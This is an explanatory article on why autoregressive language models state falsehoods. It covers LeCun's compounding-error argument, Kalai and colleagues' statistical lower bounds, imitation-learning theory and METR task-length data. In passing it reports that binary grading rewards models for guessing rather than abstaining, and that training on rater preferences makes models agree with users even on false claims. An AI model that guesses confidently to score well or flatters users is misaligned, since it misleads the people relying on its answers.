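# Factuality and steerability of autoregressive language models, and the architectures proposed to improve them

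## What autoregressive models are and what has been claimed about them

An autoregressive language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on the text before it. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. They write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. Since 2023 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, has argued that the piece-by-piece method causes these errors and that no amount of further training will make such models factual or controllable. Other researchers attribute the errors to the text the models learn from, the training objective, or the way benchmarks grade answers. If the method is at fault, a different kind of system is needed, but if the training or grading is at fault, a new system that kept them would have the same problem.

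### How a model answers a question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply in day-month form, and only if it knew the answer. In three attempts the model gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

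To produce such an answer, the model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the usual size of this list as 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The network then computes a score for every token on the list. A function called softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives a probability for each token. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. Suppose the answer can begin with only three tokens, "03", "15" and "01", and their scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, as in a worked example from Krishnamurthy. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network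 again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end marker.

A setting called the temperature divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the share of "03" rises to 0.86, and at 2 it falls to 0.50. A lower temperature would probably have made DeepSeek-V3's three answers agree more often, but it would not have made them right.

If the draws produce "03", then a hyphen, then "07", the probability of the whole answer to the question *q* is a product:

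$$P(\text{03-07} \mid q) = P(\text{03} \mid q)\times P(\text{-} \mid q, \text{03})\times P(\text{07} \mid q, \text{03-})$$

If the opening token has probability 0.66 and the other two have, say, 0.99 and 0.20, the probability of the whole sequence is their product, about 0.13. This is the chain rule of probability, and *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that it holds for every distribution over sequences. Suppose we knew how likely the best imaginable writer of answers was to choose each next token, given the ones before it. If we drew tokens in order from those probabilities, the output would have exactly the same distribution as that writer's own answers. Writing from left to right therefore doesn't rule out any kind of text in principle.

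However, this guarantee establishes only that a suitable next-token predictor exists, not that a real network can compute it or that training will find it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, makes a comparison with books, which can be output word by word in a single pass but generally take many iterations to write. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, LeCun (2024) similarly objects that these models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. A model can partly get around this by writing out intermediate reasoning, since the network runs again for each extra token.

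Training sets these probabilities in two stages. In the first, developers run the network over 1 to 20 trillion tokens of text, by Krishnamurthy's figures, and at every position adjust it to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They minimise a loss, the sum of −log *p*(next token) over the whole corpus. During this stage the network always receives the real preceding text and never its own output, a practice called teacher forcing. The loss does not measure whether the text is true, so if an obituary misprints a date, the loss falls when the model gives the misprint a higher probability. This stage produces a base model. If the training text mentions a birthday once or never, a base model can easily learn that a date belongs at that point without learning which date.

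Post-training then shifts the probabilities so that the model behaves like an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. Developers then train the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly, while keeping it close to the original model. Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics or coding, developers can reward correct ones directly. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong date, so guessing a date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Post-training doesn't change how the model generates text, so the model remains autoregressive.

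### Hallucination, factuality, calibration, abstention and steerability

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that its source does not support. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call a contradiction of the source *intrinsic* and an unsupported addition *extrinsic*. In their example, a model is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" is intrinsic because it contradicts the reference text. Naming the correct author but adding that she "completed the manuscript in 1797" is extrinsic because the reference text does not support the addition, which may well be true. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and use *extrinsic* for statements that contradict the training data or the outside world. Two published hallucination rates can differ solely because they use different definitions.

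Factuality is the extent to which a model's statements about the world are true. It differs from fidelity to a source, because an accurate summary of a false article is faithful but not factual.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still usually be wrong. If it spread its probability evenly over 365 dates when asked for strangers' birthdays, it would be well calibrated but name the wrong day 364 times in 365. Post-training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but matched less closely after reinforcement learning.

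Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". It removes false statements without adding true ones. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the extreme case of a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model", which would never hallucinate but would be useless. A fair test therefore has to count abstentions separately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a benchmark of short factual questions that grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

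Counting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but it got only about a quarter of the questions it attempted right, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got nearly half. Both models are autoregressive, so generation order cannot explain why one gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other.

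Steerability, or controllability, is how reliably a user or developer can make the output meet a stated requirement without unwanted side effects. It varies with the requirement. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave all three birthday answers in the day-month form that the prompt asked for, but failed each time to follow the condition "if you know". Steerability can also conflict with factuality, since a model that follows every instruction will write a false biography on request. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a listener's notes, reports LeCun's complaint that people can persuade these models that 2+2=5. According to Krishnamurthy, one cause is that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so training on their ratings makes agreement more likely.

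People also judge steerability by two standards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* calls GPT-5 steerable because it can follow very detailed instructions "with high accuracy", which is a standard based on how often the model follows instructions. LeCun asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", which is closer to a guarantee. A model that follows 99 out of 100 instructions meets OpenAI's standard but not LeCun's.

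### Order, network and training objective

Criticism of "autoregressive LLMs" often conflates three things. The *order of generation* is the loop described above, in which the program adds one token at a time and revises none. The *network* is the function inside the loop that turns the text so far into scores. Most current models use a transformer, where each position can draw directly on every earlier position in its window. A state-space model such as Mamba instead carries a fixed-size running summary from token to token. The *training objective* is what developers adjust the network to optimise, which in base training is how well it matches the distribution of text. These three can vary separately. Mamba, for example, can generate autoregressively just as a transformer can, and BERT, an older Google model, is a transformer that fills in masked words in the middle of a sentence.

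Bachmann and Nagarajan built an experiment that separates these parts. They generated graphs in which several paths lead out from one central node. The model receives a list of the edges, the start and the goal, and must write out the path that reaches the goal. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead to see which path ends at the goal. Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct path so far, so it can find nearly every later node by looking up the one edge that leads onward. It learns this lookup but not how to choose the first step. A transformer and Mamba, which have different architectures, both failed this way, even on new graphs of the same kind as those in training, although the task can be solved simply by tracing the path backwards from the goal. Changing the training objective so that the model predicts several future tokens at once avoided the failure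 in some settings. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that no checker added afterwards could recover a plan that the model had never learned.

Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Part of the problem is that the model receives the word as tokens, roughly D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and arrives at 1. R1 is also autoregressive, and writing one token after another helped it count correctly.

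Kalai and colleagues attribute errors such as invented birthdays to the training objective, which fits a model to the distribution of text. Their analysis assumes neither next-word prediction nor a transformer. In their view, a model's ability to complete text word by word is no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. If they are right, a model trained to match the same text but filling in its answer in a different order would still invent birthdays.

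That does not rule out the order of generation as a source of error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a particular architecture can add errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that small mistakes can accumulate when a model uses its own output as input. They consider this a real shortcoming of autoregressive inference, though they note that a system able to check its output and backtrack might fix it.

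### LeCun's claim from 2023 to 2026

In November 2022 Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew it after three days of criticism over invented papers and other fabrications. ChatGPT was released at the end of that month and was received much more warmly. LeCun first made the claim on 13 February 2023, in a numbered list of opinions about current autoregressive models. He wrote that they are useful as writing aids but make things up and neither plan nor reason, that human feedback can mitigate this but not fix it, and that connecting them to tools such as search engines is far from trivial. He predicted that better systems would come that are "factual, non toxic and controllable. They just won't be auto-regressive LLMs", as quoted the next day in Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the AI Genius Who is Obsessed with LLMs*.

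That sentence contains a negative claim about one kind of model and a promise about its successors, and the two need different evidence. A proof that the autoregressive loop must fail would not show that any particular replacement succeeds.

LeCun explained the negative claim in a Twitter thread, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces. LeCun argued that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer, that training can make them rarer without eliminating the problem, and that a solution would have to make language models "non auto-regressive while preserving their fluency". LeCun put the claim more strongly in the Harvard lecture of March 2024, on a slide saying that autoregressive models "are doomed", that they "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA,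 World Models and the Future of AI*, showed almost the same slide at New York University that September, adding that the formula behind it assumes that errors are independent.

The 2026 versions of the claim are different in kind. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun objects that "there's no search in a pure LLM". He says that systems that generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best one are "no longer pure LLMs", though he considers this a very primitive form of search. The narrower wording makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about products. If adding a search step takes a system outside the definition, a reliable chatbot built from an autoregressive model and a checker would not be evidence against the claim.

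LeCun changed the target of his criticism again in *World Models* (2026), a lecture he gave at Brown University in April 2026. The "doomed" slide and its formula are gone. He now criticises generative models as a class, including diffusion models as well as LLMs, arguing that they must predict every detail of their data and cannot do so for noisy, continuous data such as video. He concedes that generative prediction "works great" for text. His own proposed world model is "applied auto-regressively in representation space", which means that it predicts the next state of a situation and then uses that prediction as input for the next one. He can therefore hardly still object to feeding a model's predictions back into it. His remaining objections are to predicting raw data and to acting without search, and they bear more on robots and sensors than on whether a chatbot gets a birthday right.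 He does still promise systems that are "controllable and safe", beyond what LLMs and other generative architectures can do. He also now has a commercial stake in world models as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion to develop them, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

The proposed remedies fall into four families. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill in many positions over repeated passes, which changes the order of generation but can leave the transformer and the aim of matching text in place. Energy-based models score each candidate answer, with low scores for good answers, and search for one with a low score. Planning world models predict how possible actions will change a situation and pick the actions whose predicted outcome best meets an objective. In LeCun's version,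 the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the raw input. The fourth family keeps the autoregressive model and adds search over several candidate answers, memory or retrieved documents, or checkers, which are programs or second models that accept or reject what it writes.

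## The argument that errors multiply with length

LeCun's slide backs the word "doomed" with one line of arithmetic. Call *e* the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun illustrates this with a tree of all possible token sequences and a smaller tree of correct ones inside it. Each token is a step along a branch, and a correct answer must stay inside the smaller tree at every step. The model stays inside with probability 1 − *e* at the first token, (1 − *e*)² through the second, and so on.

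If *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. The probability of a correct answer halves every ln 2 / −ln(1 − *e*) tokens, which here is 69 tokens, or about 50 English words. If *e* is 0.1%, it halves every 693 tokens, or about 520 words. When errors are ten times rarer, answers can be about ten times longer at the same reliability. But at any fixed error rate above zero, the probability still falls towards zero as answers get longer.

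The algebra is right, but whether it describes a language model depends on three assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists them: *e* is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

### The three assumptions

Most tokens carry almost no risk of error. When DeepSeek-V3 generated the false birthday 03-07, nearly all the risk was in the digits rather than the hyphen. Suppose a short biography contains five facts, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and nothing else in it can go wrong. The probability that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or 90%, whether the biography has 100 tokens or 1,000. The probability of a fully correct biography still falls exponentially, but with the number of facts rather than the number of tokens. With 50 such facts, it would be only 36%.

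Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose an answer contains ten statements, each wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten statements are right 35% of the time. But if the model gets every statement wrong when it misreads the question and none wrong otherwise, all ten are right 90% of the time. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an online reply to the slide, objects that the tokens of an answer depend strongly on one another, so multiplying probabilities as if they were independent overstates how quickly models go wrong.

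Snowballing, in which one false statement leads to others, does not make the formula too optimistic, because *e* only has to describe the risk of an error while the answer is still correct. Later errors can make a wrong answer worse without lowering the probability of a fully correct one.

A model can recover from an error if only the final result has to be correct, since it can write a wrong intermediate value and fix it later. It can't recover if a correct answer must contain no false statement anywhere. Another commenter on *Contra LeCun* thinks self-correction alone refutes the slide, because models that write out their working sometimes correct themselves, which means the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

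Miranda suggests modelling recovery as a chain with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a model that is off track has a 10% chance of recovering. If *p*ₙ is the probability of being on track after *n* steps, then

$$p_{n+1} = 0.99\,p_n + 0.10\,(1-p_n)$$

For a model that starts on track, the solution is *p*ₙ = 0.909 + 0.091 × 0.89ⁿ. After 10 steps the model is on track 94% of the time. After 69 steps, where the original formula gives 50%, the figure is 91%, and it stays there however long the model continues.

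The 91% is the chance that the model is on track at a given moment, whereas (1 − *e*)ⁿ is the chance that it has never gone off track. Over 1,000 steps, this model would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of a flawless run. It would go wrong about nine times and take ten steps on average to recover each time. The 91% figure is the relevant one for a mathematics problem where only the last line matters, but the reader of a biography would come across about nine stretches of error.

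Recovery also requires some sign of the mistake. A calculation error may make two lines of the model's output contradict each other, but an invented birthday gives no such sign when the model rereads it.

A checker can provide the missing sign that a step is wrong. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs and can reject an invalid step so that the model tries again. Suppose each step of a 100-step proof has a 10% chance of being wrong. Without a checker, the proof is right about once in 38,000 attempts. If the checker catches every wrong step and the model gets three independent tries at each, a step fails only 0.1% of the time and the proof succeeds 90% of the time. Miranda therefore considers the important comparison to be between autoregressive models with and without a checker, rather than between autoregressive and energy-based models. Miranda proposes fitting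 both the formula and the recovery chain to the success rates of real systems at different lengths, but has not reported results.

### The origin of the argument in imitation learning

The argument predates chatbots and was made about imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. But the recordings cover only situations the expert encountered. If the program steers slightly wrong, it ends up where the expert never drove and is more likely to steer wrong again. Next-token training has the same structure. Human writers are the expert, and a network trained on their text by teacher forcing later has to continue its own. Researchers call the resulting problem exposure bias.

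*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reviews Ross and Bagnell's classical analysis from 2010. Suppose the program earns up to one point per step and disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations the expert reaches. The program can lose all the later points after an early error, so its expected loss over *H* steps can reach about ε*H*² points, whereas *H* unconnected predictions would lose only ε*H*. With ε at 0.1%, the bound is 10 points out of 100 on a 100-step task and 40 out of 200 on a 200-step task.

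In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The program acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the action it should have taken, and the program trains on those labels as well. The loss then grows only in proportion to *H*, if one wrong action does limited damage when the expert takes over afterwards.

*Contra LeCun* quotes a commenter, Razied, who applied this reasoning to ChatGPT playing chess. At some point the model writes that a queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has to continue a text unlike anything in its training, and its moves get worse. Razied argued that fixing this would take a dataset many times larger than the internet, made up of model mistakes with human corrections.

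Razied softened this position in the discussion that followed, arguing that a model can learn to recover from small grammatical errors because the internet contains many that are followed by correct text. Its grammar may therefore stay sound at any length. The problem should be worst in the kinds of text where people do not correct themselves publicly, such as scientific papers. Razied also repeated the chess test with GPT-4, which played legal, decent moves for about 25 turns before it lost track of the board and suggested three illegal ones.

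Razied's second argument, from information theory, was that if a model's next-token probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, the probability that humans would produce its exact text shrinks exponentially with length, compared with typical human text. This is true but proves little about factual errors, because a writer who prefers "big" to "large" also diverges from the average writer exponentially fast without saying anything false. *Contra LeCun* replied that text should be judged by whether it makes sense, not by how closely it matches what a human would have written.

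### When errors grow with length

Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, which developers already use to train language models. As a simple case, suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and training uses 1,000 recorded sequences to choose among 1,000 candidate networks, one of which copies the expert exactly. A candidate that goes wrong somewhere in more than 1% of sequences will almost certainly disagree with at least one recording, so training can reject it. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence that every remaining candidate goes wrong in at most 1% of whole sequences, whether these are 10 tokens long or 10,000. A bad candidate has more chances to fail in longer sequences, but training also has more chances to detect its errors.

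The *e* in LeCun's formula then falls as the training sequences get longer, rather than staying fixed. The theorem requires that some available network matches the expert, that the total score has a fixed range (as when an answer is either right or wrong), and that the same network acts at every step, as in a transformer. If each step has a separate network, the dependence on length returns.

Foster and colleagues also trained imitators to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game, at several task lengths. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow with task length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. In simplified experiments with transformers generating text, the gap was largely independent of length, though they call these results "more nuanced".

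For language models, the least realistic of these conditions is that some available network matches the expert, since no real network reproduces the distribution of all internet text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when this condition fails. It compares distributions over whole sequences using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It shows that in some cases the best network in a class is within ε² of the target, but next-token training picks one whose distance grows with sequence length *H* like ε²*H* until it reaches a ceiling. If ε² is 0.0001 and sequences have 1,000 tokens, the chosen network can be roughly 0.1 from the target, about a thousand times further than the best one.

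They also proved that no training objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this growth in general. A method that compares distributions over whole sequences avoids it, but takes too much computation to be practical. For a simplified class of autoregressive models, no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating the growth, assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography holds. More computation can partly reduce the growth, at least when there are only two possible tokens.

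This is the best theoretical support for LeCun's worry, but the errors it describes come from the training objective and the amount of computation needed, not the order of generation. The better network that training fails to find is also autoregressive. The barrier applies to methods that imitate text token by token. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning that rewards whole answers, which also trains the network on its own output, much as DAgger does. All of this theory measures how well a network copies its source, including the source's mistakes.

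### How fast the error rate can fall

The formula allows for training to make errors rarer without eliminating them, as LeCun argues, but it sets no lower limit on *e*. At one error per million tokens, the probability of an error-free answer would fall to half at about 693,000 tokens, the length of a very long novel. The claim that these models "cannot be made factual" therefore depends on how small *e* can get and what reducing it would require.

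Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that scaling cannot bring language models up to scientific standards of reliability because it would take a prohibitive amount of resources. They start from scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, in which a model's loss falls as a power of the resources put into it. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, cutting the loss to a tenth takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. With OpenAI's exponent of 0.05 for computation, it takes 10²⁰ times the computation. Monte Carlo simulation, a random-sampling method common in physics, needs only 100 times the computation to cut its error to a tenth.

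The weak step is treating the loss as an error rate. If "big" and "large" fit equally well, a model that gives each a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 even though it has made no error. Coveney and Succi partly concede this, noting that slightly mispredicting a word often does no harm, especially in intermediate reasoning that the model can revise, and that pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. They also limit their analysis to plain language models, though they doubt that agents built from such models will do much better.

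### What data on task length show

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* seems to test the formula directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people took. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

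In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

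The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a constant hazard could explain METR's early data. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and each agent's half-life equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour half-life would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of up to 39 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than two minutes.

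On this model, going from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week in 20 months means the failure rate per minute of human work fell almost fifty-fold. By Coveney and Succi's arithmetic, a gain of that size would require far more than ten billion times the resources. The comparison is rough, because the tasks changed and the agents improved in ways besides lower loss, but it is another reason not to infer error rates from scaling laws.

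METR's results for GPT-5 fit the constant hazard poorly. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. METR now makes six attempts at each task. If each attempt had about a 50% chance of success, all six would succeed only about 1 time in 64. Failures cluster by task, presumably because some tasks contain a step that the agent can't do. The average success rate over many tasks can fall smoothly with length even if hardly any individual task follows that curve.

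Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relation was close to linear. Under a constant hazard, success should fall substantially over that range, from 95% on two-minute tasks to 50% on 30-minute tasks for an agent with a 30-minute half-life.

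METR's curve cannot be used to tell which shape is right, because METR chose its form in advance. It is logistic in the logarithm of task length (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*) and can fall much more slowly than Ord's constant-hazard curve. At ten times the horizon, one such logistic curve gives 9% success, while a constant hazard gives 0.1%. The horizons are less certain than their trend. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, plausible systematic errors in the human task times move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variant of the analysis changes the doubling time by less than 10%.

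The larger obstacle to using these data against LeCun is that METR tests agents that use tools and work over many steps, not text generation alone. A typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again is recovering from mistakes, which the formula rules out. Success on week-long tasks therefore shows that a system built around an autoregressive model can work for a long time without a fatal error, but not that the model could write the finished program in one pass.

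METR's main tasks also have answers that a program can check, and agents do worse on other work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's horizons with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon reported by OpenAI and 41 times the one reported by Google. An agent's error rate evidently depends on the kind of work as well as its length, so a single *e* cannot represent it.

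## Statistical lower bounds on false statements

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model can state falsehoods even if its source contains none and the model copies that source as well as the data allow. They also proved a lower limit on the rate of false statements. The limit depends on how many facts the training text mentions only once.

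### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a training set contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three come from obituaries of three different people. Comparing each statement with the other nine gives an estimate of how likely the next birthday statement from the same sources is to concern someone new. Only the three obituary statements concern people whom the other nine don't mention, so the eleventh statement has roughly a 30% chance of concerning someone new.

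This method is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. It estimates the *missing mass*, the probability that the next item drawn is not in the sample. The *singleton rate* is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Here it is 3/10, because three people appear only once and the rate is a share of the ten statements, not of the five people. An estimate from ten statements is crude, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of statements.

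Suppose a base model learns from these ten statements and then produces its own birthday statements. If it matches its sources, about 30% of the statements it produces will concern people outside the training set. The model has no information about those people's birthdays, so each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Almost 30% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, although all ten training statements were true.

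Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into a theorem. In its simplest form, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Miscalibration here means how far the frequency of a model's statements departs from their frequency in the source text, after grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities. It does not measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that abstained whenever it was unsure would be badly miscalibrated in this sense, because abstentions are rare in the source text.

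The third term limits where the theorem is useful. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so for birthdays the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is positive only when the singleton rate is above 82%. The bound is more informative for facts with far more false alternatives. Kalai and Vempala's main example is a post about who ate what, when, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, about half of the ones a calibrated model generates would be false.

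This lower bound cannot be raised much in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that memorises the training facts. If the singleton rate is 30%, the program states one of these facts 70% of the time and a random unseen statement the rest of the time. It is very nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

The theorem does not imply that a model will invent book titles or get sums wrong. Most publications appear many times in a large body of text, on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Models nevertheless make both kinds of error, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that different architectures and learning algorithms may reduce them. Part of LeCun's claim could therefore hold for these errors, but not for invented birthdays.

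### From generating text to classifying it

The 2023 theorem did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Their argument starts from the idea that generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text, because a model that avoids errors can, in effect, tell the two apart.

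They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test if a simple rule turns its probabilities into labels: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The theorem relates the model's rate of generating errors, err, to its rate of mislabelling items in this test, err_iiv (for "is it valid?"):

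$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is the ratio of valid texts to errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to all texts it rates above the threshold with the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

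The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The rule mislabels errors above the threshold as valid. The model generates each of these errors with probability greater than 1/|*E*|, but each makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the labelling error rate. Below the threshold, the rule mislabels valid texts because the model gives them too little probability. The model's total probability below the threshold must be within δ of the training distribution's. Valid texts there account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must belong to errors.

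A single birthday question shows how tight the inequality can be. Suppose the training text never mentions the person, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date invalid, including the right one. It mislabels all of the valid half of the test and none of the invalid half, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

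There is also reason to expect a small δ after base training. Suppose a developer multiplied the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by some factor, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the training loss would change as that factor moved away from 1. If δ were large, this adjustment would lower the loss, so training should already have made it, provided the network is flexible enough.

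### Sources of classification error

The inequality is useful because researchers have studied the causes of classification error for decades. For invented birthdays, the cause is that no pattern links a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues model such facts by picking the correct answer to each question at random, independently of all the others. With *N* training examples, any learning method then satisfies the following with 99% probability:

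$$\text{err} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The second term therefore lowers the bound by about 0.5 percentage points, compared with the 82 points lost in the 2023 theorem. With 100 million examples, the third term lowers it by about another 1.5 points. If the singleton rate is 20%, a perfectly calibrated base model must therefore give false answers to at least 18% of birthday questions. Country capitals have a singleton rate near zero, so the bound allows a model to get them all right, and in practice models rarely get them wrong.

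The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on the observation that if the training text never answers a question, the trained model cannot depend on the correct answer. The mathematics would be the same if someone chose the answer, such as a date, only after training had finished, so a model of any design would have to guess.

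Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve this. The theorem already allows for them, and a calibrated model learns to abstain as often as its sources do. Those sources abstain when the writer, rather than the model, lacks the information. The writer of an obituary normally knows the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will give one whether or not it has learned the date.

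A model can also make errors because its architecture cannot represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from only the previous two. Such a model might have to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must give "her mind" the same probability each time, and likewise "his mind". Whatever those probabilities are, it will be wrong half the time on average. A transformer can avoid this error because it uses the whole sentence.

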